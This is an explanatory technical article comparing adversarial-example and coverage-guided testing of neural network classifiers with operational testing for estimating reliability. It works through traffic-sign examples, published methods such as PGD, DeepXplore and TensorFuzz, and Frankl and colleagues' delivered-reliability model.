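# Adversarial-example testing of neural networks and the estimation of reliability in critical applications

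## Testing a neural network: the basic concepts

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to examples during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Adversarial-example testing is a widely studied way to look for errors in such networks. A tester takes an input that the network handles correctly, changes it slightly, and checks whether the network now gets it wrong. Reliability engineering, an older discipline that deals with hardware and conventional software, studies how often a system will fail in use. Someone who has to approve a network for a critical application may have many adversarial test results and still not know how often the network will fail.

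The number of altered images that a network misreads in testing does not show how often it will fail in use, because the number does not measure how often such inputs occur. Suppose a tester finds 500 altered images of traffic signs that a network misreads, and the operator of a fleet of vehicles using that network asks how often it will misread a sign on the road. If the alterations are faint pixel patterns computed by a search program, and each image has one chance in a trillion of being the camera's next input, together they account for one misreading in two billion inputs. But if all 500 show wet signs in low sun, the network misreads every sign in that condition, and one sign in fifty on the fleet's routes appears in it, then the network misreads at least 2% of signs. The count is the same in both cases, but the contribution to errors on the road differs by a factor of forty million.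 The count also depends on how long the tester runs the search program, and a longer run might have found 5,000 images with no change in the network.

### Labels, oracles and the missing specification

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Before training, people label each example image with the class they judge to be correct. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs mostly agree with the labels.

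Testing a trained classifier on a new image requires an oracle, a procedure that decides whether the classifier's answer is right. In the notation of *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a test on input x fails when the class that the network predicts differs from O(x), the class that the oracle assigns. The same paper notes that developers have no direct access to O, since if they had, they would not need to train a network to approximate it. Paying people to label every new test image is slow and expensive. Some testers instead compare several networks built for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error, but *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) found that this method misses errors that all the networks share and flags some correct answers as wrong. Since an oracle can be wrong, a failure may go undetected. Zhao (2026), in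 *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes the failure from the judgement about it. By this distinction, a network that reads 80 on a sign showing 50 has failed even if the labeller did not notice.

Conventional software has less of this problem because its developers can usually write down what it should do. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, define a specification as a set of allowed input-output pairs. A program fails on an input when the input and its output are not one of those pairs. Nobody has such a set for recognising stop signs in camera images. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that rules can only partly specify human categories such as "pedestrian" and that the rest requires examples. Developers use training for this reason.

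Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot serve as the specification, because a specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases, while a training set is a finite list that may not even represent future inputs. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, assumes complete specifications. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods the standard recommends no longer apply, even for a model whose workings people can read. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that engineers face the same difficulty with perception systems, so they cannot fully verify these systems and their tests remain incomplete.

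ISO/PAS 8800, newer guidance for artificial intelligence in vehicles, works around the gap by recommending that engineers derive safety requirements from several sources, including definitions of the input space and weaknesses observed in operation (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the guidance assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates and similar targets for the component. An error rate describes how often the component fails in use, so a list of failing images cannot be compared with it.

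### Norm balls and adversarial examples

Labeling new inputs costs money, so testers reuse existing labels. They start from a seed, an input with a known label, and generate new inputs close enough to it that the label should still apply. Test generators usually start from seeds that the classifier labels correctly, as the generators compared in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) did.

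Calling two images "close" requires a measure of distance. A common one, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A norm ball contains all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input, under a stated measure of distance. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1, the L∞ norm ball of radius 0.03 around a photograph contains every image that differs from it by at most 0.03 at each pixel. To a person, every image in a small enough ball shows the same sign. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this as an automatic oracle, in which a generated image passes if the network gives it the same class as the nearest labelled input. This assumes that the ball is small enough for no image inside it to deserve a different label.

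An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong even though it is close to one the network handles correctly. The difference between the two inputs can be natural, such as mud on a road sign, or malicious, such as vandalism. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the term for both kinds but limit their method to natural disturbances, because a probability distribution is a poor model of what an attacker will do.

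An attack that works on a neural network in the laboratory may not work on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. The paper identifies spatial memorization, a common design feature, as one possible major cause. This feature is part of the system around the network, so testing only the network will not reveal its effect.

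### The operational profile and the failure probability

What the fleet operator needs in addition to failing inputs is a description of use. The operational profile, Q(x), is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will receive in use. It gives each possible input x the probability of being the next to arrive, and these probabilities add up to 1. The failure probability θ, the probability that the next input in use causes a failure, is then a sum over the failing inputs only:

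θ = Σ Q(x), over all x on which the network fails.

An input that causes a failure but never occurs in operation adds nothing to θ. For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral. Engineers call θ the probability of failure on demand for a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, and the probability of misclassification per input for a classifier.

If successive inputs are independent draws from Q and the network stays unchanged, it handles each one correctly with probability 1 − θ, so the probability of handling N inputs without a failure is (1 − θ)^N. Frankl and colleagues take this as the program's reliability over N executions. They also note that nobody knows in advance which inputs fail, and that anyone who did could repair the program without testing it. Assessors therefore have to estimate θ statistically.

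Q is also hard to obtain. For many applications, assessors cannot build a profile that lists every input, so they group inputs into types. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns systems of several language models, divides the possible inputs into non-overlapping types of similar difficulty and estimates the probability of each from a log of past use. The table below does this for the traffic-sign classifier, with invented figures for two fleets that run the same network.

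| Type of input | Share of inputs, motorway fleet | Share of inputs, rural fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign by day | 0.700 | 0.550 | pass |
| Clean sign by night | 0.200 | 0.200 | pass |
| Wet or dirty sign | 0.080 | 0.150 | pass |
| Sign half hidden by branches | 0.019 | 0.099 | fail |
| Sign with a pattern of stickers | 0.001 | 0.001 | fail |

For the motorway fleet, θ = 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.020. The chance of reading 100 signs without an error is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Suppose the tester's 500 images all belong to the sticker row, and the developers repair the network's errors on all of them, so that the whole row passes. θ falls to 0.019 and the chance of 100 correct readings rises to about 15%. If they had repaired the branches row instead, θ would have fallen to 0.001 and the chance would have risen to about 90%.

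For the rural fleet, θ is 0.100, five times as high, even though the network is the same. Zhao concludes more generally that reliability depends on the user as well as the software, since two people who run the same program may encounter inputs on which it fails at very different rates.

The table simplifies by marking each type of sign as a pass or a fail. A real network will read some half-hidden signs and misread others, so the assessor replaces the mark with the fraction of that type that the network misreads, and multiplies this fraction by the type's share.

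Independence is harder to ensure. Twenty camera frames of one half-hidden sign show the same branches and will tend to fail together, so (1 − θ)^N is wrong if N counts frames. Counting each encounter with a sign as one input helps, but neighbouring signs still share the weather and the road. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

### Debug testing and operational testing

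Frankl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of testing by their goal. Debug testing seeks failures so that developers can repair them, regardless of how often they occur in use. Operational testing estimates reliability by running the system on inputs drawn with the frequencies expected in use. They add that the names are arbitrary and that most techniques serve both goals to some degree. Zhao calls operational testing "acceptance testing", and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call it "assessment testing" in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*.

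Operational testing and debug testing differ in how the tester chooses inputs. An operational tester picks x with probability Q(x), so the chance of catching a failure on x is proportional to how much that failure reduces reliability. A debug tester who suspects that the network will fail on x picks it with high probability, whatever Q(x) is. Perfect debug testing would select only inputs that cause failures.

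Only the operational tester can estimate θ, the probability of failure in use, by dividing the number of failures by the number of tests. If the tester draws 10,000 independent inputs from the motorway fleet's operational profile and the network misreads 200, the estimate is 0.02. If a debug tester gets 500 failures from 600 attempts, the ratio of 83% measures how good the search program is at finding failures in this network. According to Frankl and colleagues, when tests are not drawn from the operational profile, the probability of hitting a failure need not be related to the probability of failure in use. A tester can sometimes correct for the selection by reweighting the results, but this requires knowing how the frequencies in the test differ from those in use, so the tester still needs the operational profile.

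Zhao compares the two activities to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol under conditions meant to resemble ordinary driving. The number of failed hill starts in lessons can't be used to work out a driver's accident rate, but practising them is still useful.

### Accuracy, robustness, safety and security

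Accuracy on a test set is the share of its labelled examples that the classifier gets right. It estimates 1 − θ only if the test set is representative of the inputs the classifier meets in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, say this may well not hold, because developers normally balance their training data across categories so that the network does well in all of them. The sign classifier would score 60% on a test set with equal numbers of signs from the five rows of the table, but it would get 98% of signs right in the motorway fleet.

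Robustness is the degree to which a network's output stays the same under small changes to its input, whether or not that output is correct. The same paper gives the extreme case of a classifier that labels every image "dogs", which is perfectly robust and useless. An older definition from software engineering, which *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) quotes, does require correct functioning under invalid inputs or stressful conditions, so readers of both literatures have to check which meaning applies.

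A failure matters for safety only if it can harm people. In Dong and colleagues' traffic-light example, a network that mistakes red for green creates a danger, while other confusions only degrade performance. A safety assessor can include only the dangerous failures in the sum for θ without changing the statistical method. Identifying those failures requires a separate hazard analysis of the whole vehicle.

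Security is protection against threats, including people who choose inputs to cause a failure. A small Q(x) gives little assurance against such people, because Q describes ordinary use and an attacker can choose the one sign in a thousand that the network misreads. An operator who fears sabotage has good reason to study the tester's 500 images, provided someone could produce them on a roadside.

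## How tests search for adversarial examples

The 500 misread signs in the traffic-sign example came from a search program. The best-known search methods date from 2017 to 2019, and testers still use them or compare new methods with them. They differ in the quantity the search increases and in what the tester counts as success. Every method involves choosing which input to start from, how to change it and which results to keep. Each of these choices could favour inputs that are common in use, but the methods below mostly don't take frequency into account.

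### Gradient search inside a norm ball

A loss function measures how badly a network's output disagrees with the correct label. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the loss, while a gradient search keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that projected gradient descent (PGD) is the strongest attack that uses only this information. One step of the search is:

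x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the image after t steps, y its correct label, w the network's parameters, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel. If a step takes the image outside the norm ball around the seed, Π moves it back to the nearest point in the ball.

Suppose a pixel of the seed has brightness 0.50, the ball has radius 0.03, α is 0.01, and the gradient at this pixel stays positive. The first three steps take the pixel to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The fourth would take it to 0.54, which is outside the ball, so Π returns it to 0.53. All other pixels move at the same time, each in its own direction. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the full radius instead.

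Testers usually report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, classified more than 89% correctly under their strongest attacks. Their network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% correctly. To check whether their search, projected gradient descent (PGD), was missing points with higher loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random positions around single images. The final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They concede that isolated points with higher loss may still exist, but gradient methods would have trouble finding them. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still used PGD to generate a third of the adversarial inputs in three of their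 four main data sets.

Frequency does appear in the formula that Mądry and colleagues use for training a robust network. They choose the parameters w that minimise

E over (x, y) from D of [ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

where D is the distribution of the data and S the set of allowed changes. The outer average gives common seeds more weight than rare ones, so if D matched the operational profile, the seeds would have the right weights. Inside each ball, however, the formula takes the maximum, which is the loss at the single worst point. To bring usage in here, one would average over the ball and weight each point by its probability in use.

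Suppose a network misreads one in ten billion of the images in the ball around one road sign and one in a hundred of those in the ball around another. If PGD finds a failure in each ball, the tester counts one failure for each sign. But if images from the two balls are equally common in use and spread evenly within each ball, the network makes 100 million times as many errors on the second sign as on the first.

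Mądry and colleagues were concerned with security, where the maximum is the right choice because an attacker would look for the worst point. The maximum can also support a claim about reliability, but only if the network classifies even the worst point in a ball correctly. Then no input in that ball adds to θ, whatever the operational profile. PGD alone can't establish this, since its search may miss a failure.

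### Searching for disagreement between networks

PGD needs a labelled seed and has to stay close to it. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) set out to test larger changes, such as different lighting, without paying people to check the results. Their program compares several networks, as described earlier, instead of using labels. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this comparison a pseudo-oracle.

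The program starts from an unlabelled seed that every network assigns to the same class c. It picks one network F_j at random, together with a neuron n that no test has activated so far. A neuron is a single computing unit of the network, and it counts as active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. The program then changes the image step by step, following the gradient, to increase the sum

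Σ_(k≠j) F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks at class c, the second drives F_j away from it, and the third activates the new neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. When F_j and the others disagree, the program saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and moves to the next seed. It stops when the tests have activated a chosen share of all neurons.

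Pei and colleagues restrict the changes so that the results stay realistic. For images, the program may brighten or darken the whole picture, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. In one of their examples, a driving network steers left when given a photograph of a road, but steers right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version. These restrictions exclude impossible changes, but they treat a level of darkness that occurs every evening the same as one that occurs once a year. Adding a fourth term to the sum, larger for more probable images, would distinguish them.

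DeepXplore lists inputs on which the networks disagree. From 2,000 seeds per run, it found between 789 and 2,000 such inputs for each of fifteen networks, taking about a second per input on average. Pei and colleagues warn that for vision tasks this count alone is a poor measure of quality, because slightly changing one failing image can produce many more.

The neuron term is meant to produce more varied failures. Pei and colleagues tested this in three runs on digits, with the term (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0). In the first run, adding the term reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776 and increased the average distance between the new images and their seeds from 237.9 to 283.3. The other two runs changed in the same directions. They measure diversity by this distance, so a set of tests scores higher the further its images are from real recorded ones.

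### Neuron coverage on a network of four neurons

The share of activated neurons is called neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Code coverage itself is of little use for neural networks, because almost every input runs the same lines. In their experiments, ten random inputs executed 100% of the code for every network but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. For a set of tests T and a threshold t:

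neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

The table shows invented outputs for a network with four neurons, n₁ to n₄. The three inputs and their shares come from the motorway fleet in the previous section.

| Input | Share in use | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign by day | 0.700 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | pass |
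| Sign half hidden by branches | 0.019 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | fail |
| Sign with stickers | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | fail |

With t = 0.5, the clean sign activates n₁ and n₂, so coverage is 50%. The half-hidden sign activates only n₁, which leaves coverage at 50%. The sign with stickers activates n₃ and raises coverage to 75%. DeepXplore would next search for an image that activates n₄.

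A tester who chose tests by coverage could drop the half-hidden sign without losing any coverage, although that row accounts for 0.019 of this fleet's failure probability of 0.020. Dropping the stickers, which account for 0.001, would reduce coverage by a third. The tester could instead weight each neuron by how often inputs in use activate it, and n₃ would then add very little to coverage.

The result also depends on the threshold. With t = 0.25 the same three images reach 100%, and with t = 0.75 they reach 50%. This may explain part of a discrepancy in the literature. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) reports that Sun and colleagues found that 25 random MNIST images activated nearly all neurons of a digit classifier. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 and report that all 10,000 test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three classifiers.

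Pei and colleagues deliberately search for rare inputs. They imagine a classifier for cars and faces with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. If the network misclassifies a red-nosed clown as a car, ordinary test images will rarely reveal the error, because few of them strongly activate both neurons.

### Finer coverage criteria

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single threshold with five criteria. It runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest outputs. Outputs between these bounds form the neuron's main region, and outputs outside them form its corner-case regions.

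| Criterion | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Sections reached, after dividing each neuron's main region into k equal parts |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Corner-case regions reached, above or below the bounds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons driven above their upper bound |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that were among the k most active in their layer at least once |
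| Top-k neuron patterns | Different combinations of most active neurons across the layers |

The first four are shares of the possible total, and the last is a plain number. If the training outputs of neuron n₁ from the example ranged from 0 to 1 and k is 4, the three images' outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 lie in the fourth, third and first sections, so they cover three of the four sections. An image that drove n₁ to 1.1 would cover its upper corner-case region. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 and 10,000 sections in their experiments.

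Ma and colleagues note that each neuron should have a statistical distribution of outputs, which would show which values are common and which are rare. Estimating it accurately for every neuron in a large network would take a lot of computation, so they keep only the two bounds. As a result, a section that half the training images reach counts as much as one that a single image reaches. The full distribution would still have described the training data rather than operational use, but it would have let the tester distinguish common behaviour from rare behaviour.

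*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that DeepGauge has no search method of its own. Ma and colleagues generated new inputs with existing attacks. They measured coverage for three classifiers of handwritten digits on the 10,000 MNIST test images, then again after adding 10,000 adversarial images. For one classifier and one attack, neuron boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects.

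This experiment only weakly supports the conclusion. Adding images can never lower coverage, so a fair test would compare adding the adversarial images with adding 10,000 more ordinary digits. Some of the paper's own results also count against the conclusion. For the same classifier, adding 10,000 images from another attack, the Carlini-Wagner method, left strong neuron activation coverage unchanged at 13.5%.

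### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is an older technique for conventional software. A program makes random changes to inputs and runs the software on them, and it keeps the changed inputs that reach new code as starting points for further changes. Odena and Goodfellow adapted this to neural networks. Their tool, TensorFuzz, begins with a collection of seeds, called the corpus, and repeats five steps:

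1. Pick an input from the corpus.
2. Change it at random, for instance by adding noise to the pixels.
3. Run the network on the result and read out the activations of some of its neurons.
4. Add the new input to the corpus if its activations lie further than a set distance from all earlier ones.
5. Save it as a test case if it meets the tester's objective, such as a numerical error or a disagreement between the network and a version with lower numerical precision.

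Unlike neuron coverage, this method sets no upper limit on the number of coverage points, and it works for any architecture. The tester judges the tool by how quickly it meets the objective.

TensorFuzz favors newer inputs in step 1, although this step would be a natural place to account for usage frequency. At time t, it picks an input that joined the corpus at time t_k with a probability proportional to e^(t_k − t). If three inputs joined at times 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities of being picked are 9%, 24% and 67%, respectively. Odena and Goodfellow found that this worked faster than giving every input the same probability. As a result, the program mostly changes images that it has already changed. The tester can optionally limit the total distance from the original seed.

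One experiment tested TensorFuzz on a digit classifier trained to an accuracy of 98%. Part of the classifier's code was deliberately written badly, so that some inputs might produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. No image in MNIST triggered the error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did, in several runs with different starting parameters.

This is a good argument for using fuzzing to find faults. An undefined value could be dangerous in a control system, and a developer who knows about the fault can remove it. But finding a fault this way reveals little about how often it occurs. This fault would be rare on digits like those in MNIST, and how quickly the fuzzer found it does not indicate its frequency.

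*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites *TensorFuzz*. Judging by its title, the newer paper refines such tools by handling inputs in batches and adapting the size of the changes.

### Selecting surprising inputs

Sometimes a tester has a large pool of unlabelled inputs but can label only a few. Kim and colleagues proposed surprise adequacy, which ranks inputs by how unusual the network's internal response is. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes its two versions. Both start from the activation trace, the list of outputs that the neurons of one layer give for an input.

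- Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) estimates how densely the traces of the training data lie around the new trace, and takes the negative logarithm of that density.
- Distance-based surprise (DSA) measures how far the new trace lies from the traces of the training data.

The tester labels the inputs with the highest scores first and counts the failures among them.

LSA includes a measure of frequency, but selecting inputs by the highest score reverses its order. An input whose trace has a density of 0.5 scores 0.7, and one with a density of 0.0001 scores 9.2, so the tester labels the second one first. If the training data resembled the inputs met in use, this would tend to put the least common inputs at the top of the list.

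Selection stays closer to actual use than the other methods in one respect, because the tester picks existing inputs instead of creating new ones. If the pool comes from a system in operation, every failure the tester finds is one that the system really met, although the proportions differ from those in operation. Selecting by surprise can also miss failures. Guerriero and colleagues give the example of an input that looks very similar to many training examples but belongs to a different class. Such an input ranks low on the list because its distance from those examples is small.

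### What the seeds carry over

These searches still have some connection to real use through the inputs they start from. PGD, DeepXplore and TensorFuzz all take their seeds from existing data, usually a test set, so the kinds of input that are common in that set are also common among the seeds. If the tester draws the seeds from a record of real use, most of them will be kinds of input that are common in use.

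Test sets are often not such a record. Pei and colleagues drew their 2,000 seeds at random, but from test sets with similar numbers of examples in each class. If the traffic-sign tester drew 2,000 seeds from a set with equal numbers of the five types of sign, 400 would be signs with stickers, compared with two in 2,000 signs from the motorway fleet.

Representative seeds would not solve the problem either, because the search moves away from them. When DeepXplore tested three networks that detect malicious Android applications, it found a disagreement between them for all 2,000 seeds. If every seed leads to a failure, the failures have the same distribution over classes as the seeds, regardless of how the network performs in use. Weighting each seed by how often inputs like it occur in use would still give a failure rate of 100%, although the three networks classified between 92.7% and 98.6%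 of unaltered test applications correctly.

The size of the allowed change also affects how closely a failing input resembles real ones. A failure inside a small norm ball is close to an input that occurs, but that does not show how probable the failing input is. If TensorFuzz alters an image hundreds of times without a distance limit, the result may have little in common with its seed.

### Whether coverage tracks failures

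Coverage could still be useful if sets of tests with higher coverage found more failures. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) explain why coverage helps with conventional programs. Inputs that run through the same part of a program tend to fail or pass together, so one test can stand for many. High coverage also requires testing parts of the program that ordinary inputs seldom reach. They argue that a neural network has no obvious counterpart to branches and paths, so nothing guarantees that inputs with similar activations will fail together.

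Pei and colleagues offer some evidence that coverage reflects variety among classes. They compared which neurons pairs of digit images activated in a network of 268, where each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. But a test set can include all ten digits, and so have high coverage, without including any image that the network misreads.

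Guerriero and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that coverage criteria may mislead testers, because the coverage of a test set correlates only weakly with the number of misclassified inputs in it. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) examined the usefulness of coverage in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* Zhao and colleagues report that the study also measured naturalness, meaning how realistic the generated images are. Naturalness matters because a search can activate new neurons with images that no camera would produce.

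Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 15 ways of choosing inputs from a pool in 30 settings that cover digits, film reviews, Android applications and steering angles for a car. In each setting, a method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs, an average of 125. The table gives the average number of failures among the chosen inputs. In the rows marked "half adversarial", half the inputs in the pool were adversarial.

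| Setting | Random choice | Neuron coverage | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, half adversarial | 61.3 | 1.8 | 125.0 |
| Film reviews, half adversarial | 39.0 | 0.0 | 120.5 |
| Android applications, half adversarial | 11.0 | 65.8 | 124.0 |
| Steering, half adversarial | 56.4 | 122.0 | not applicable |
| Average of 22 classification settings | 15.6 | 8.6 | 105.1 |
| Average of 8 steering settings | 38.3 | 66.1 | not applicable |

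In classification, selecting inputs by neuron coverage found about half as many failures as selecting them at random. On the digits it found almost none, although the network got half the pool wrong. In steering, it was among the best group of methods in six of eight settings, but all eight use variants of one driving data set. The k-multisection criterion from DeepGauge shows the same split, with about 13.5 failures in classification and 52 in steering. A tester can't tell in advance whether higher coverage will bring more failures or fewer. The study used coverage only to choose from existing inputs, so coverage might still help guide a search for new ones.

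Coverage was more useful for choosing inputs for retraining. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers further on the chosen inputs, the k-multisection criterion gave the largest average gain in accuracy, 4.37 percentage points. A method that directly measures the variety of the inputs gave an average gain of 4.31 points.

Distance-based surprise does find failures, since on average 84% of the inputs it chose were misclassified. But it was the worst of all the methods for estimating accuracy, with an average error of 73 percentage points, compared with 2 for random choice.

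Many of the failures found in testing probably have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar misclassified inputs into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check this on the digits, they retrained a network on most of one cluster. Accuracy rose by 67 percentage points on the rest of that cluster and by 21 on the others, so the clusters roughly match the report's notion of a failure region. For one network that classifies film reviews, distance-based surprise found 124 failures in an average of 2.25 clusters, while random choice found fewer failures (18) but more clusters (3). The cluster counts need some caution because, for one Android network, the study lists an average of 0.25 failures and 4.25 clusters under random choice, which cannot both be right.

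## Why the number of failures found does not measure reliability

In 1984 Ed Adams published a study of nine of IBM's most widely used software products. He examined every failure report for these products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. About a third of the faults he found each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, on average. People notice such faults because many customers run the same program. With 5,000 installations, such a fault causes about one failure a year.

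Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint Adams's figures. The table gives the averages over the nine products.

| Years of use between failures from one such fault | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
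| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The shares of failures in the last column are calculated by dividing each class's share of faults by its years between failures, then scaling the eight results to add up to 100%. Before scaling, the result is about 0.007 for the faults that cause failures least often (33.4 / 5,000) and about 0.25 for those that cause them most often (0.4 / 1.58). There are more than eighty times as many 5,000-year faults as 1.58-year faults, but a typical user sees nearly forty times as many failures from the 1.58-year faults.

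Repairs to the two rarest classes of fault made up 61.6% of all repairs but prevented 2.9% of failures, while repairs to the two most frequent classes made up 1.4% and prevented 53.7%. The share of faults in the rarest class varied little between products, from 31.2% to 34.3%.

Cobb and Mills were promoting Cleanroom, a development method that relies on operational testing, and they used the table to compare it with coverage testing. They assume that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one, and calculate that the next repair after operational testing therefore improves the mean time to failure 21 times as much as the next repair after coverage testing. Their formula leaves out the average for coverage testing. With that average included, the same table gives a factor of about 30, because a fault picked in proportion to its frequency causes 0.25 failures a year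 on average, compared with 0.0084 for a fault picked without regard to frequency. The factor holds only for the first repair, because operational testing soon finds the frequent faults.

Zhao uses a simpler calculation from the study as an illustration. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. The calculation assumes that the rates of separate faults add up.

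Zhao and colleagues apply the lesson to neural networks in their paper on operational adversarial examples. They argue that a tester with a limited budget should not aim to find as many adversarial examples as possible, because many of them may occur as rarely in use as Adams's 5,000-year faults. They present no experiment, and Adams's shares come from conventional programs, so they need not hold for networks. A mathematical model can show which properties of a network and a search would make the argument hold.

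### A model of testing and repair

Frankl and colleagues compare testing methods by delivered reliability, the reliability that users experience after testing and repair. Earlier comparisons mostly used the probability that a set of tests finds at least one failure, which treats all failures as equal.

Their model avoids the word "fault". Programmers can repair the same failure in many ways, and two debugging teams working on the same program might end up with different lists of faults. The model uses failure regions instead, each being a set of failing inputs that one repair removes together. It makes four assumptions:

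- The failure regions do not overlap.
- The tester draws each test independently from the same distribution.
- The oracle notices every failure.
- Each failure leads to a repair that removes its whole region and adds no new failures.

Region i has a failure rate q_i, the probability that an input in use falls in it, and a detection rate d_i, the probability that one debug test does. Before testing, θ is the sum of all the q_i. One test misses region i with probability 1 − d_i, so T tests all miss it with probability (1 − d_i)^T. If they miss it, the region still contributes q_i to θ, and if one of them hits it, the repair reduces its contribution to zero. The expected contribution is therefore q_i(1 − d_i)^T. Adding up the regions gives

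E(θ) after debug testing = Σ q_i (1 − d_i)^T

An operational test falls in region i exactly as often as an input in use does, so q_i takes the place of d_i:

E(θ) after operational testing = Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^T

The same reasoning gives the expected number of regions that debug testing finds:

expected number found = Σ [1 − (1 − d_i)^T]

This last formula does not contain q_i, so two networks with the same detection rates have the same expected count, even if one fails a thousand times as often in use.

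With a single failure region, debug testing delivers better reliability than operational testing exactly when its detection rate, d, is greater than operational testing's rate, q. With many regions, debug testing can have the higher detection rate for nearly all of them and still deliver worse reliability.

### The debugger's nightmare

Frankl and colleagues describe a program with many failure regions, each of which debug testing detects at the same rate d. One region has a failure rate above d, and the rest have failure rates far below d. If there are enough regions, a debug test is more likely to cause a failure than an operational test, but most of the regions that debug testing uncovers rarely cause failures in use. They call this the "debugger's nightmare", because the work "goes on and on with apparent success" but barely improves reliability.

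An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has one large failure region, such as signs half hidden by branches, with q = 10⁻³. The tester's search program rarely produces such images, so d = 10⁻⁵. The classifier also has 1,000 small failure regions, each a faint pixel pattern with q = 10⁻⁸ and d = 5 × 10⁻⁴. Before testing, θ = 10⁻³ + 1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.00101. The table compares the two methods after 1,000 tests.

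| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the large region | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| Expected number of small regions found | 393 | 0.01 |
| Expected θ after repair | 0.000996 | 0.000378 |
| Reduction in θ | 1.4% | 63% |

Under debug testing, each small region survives with probability (1 − 0.0005)^1000 = 0.606, so the tester finds about 393 of them. The large region survives with probability (1 − 0.00001)^1000 = 0.990. Expected θ is then 0.001 × 0.990 + 0.00001 × 0.606, or about 0.000996. Under operational testing, the large region survives with probability 0.999^1000 = 0.368, and almost all the small regions remain.

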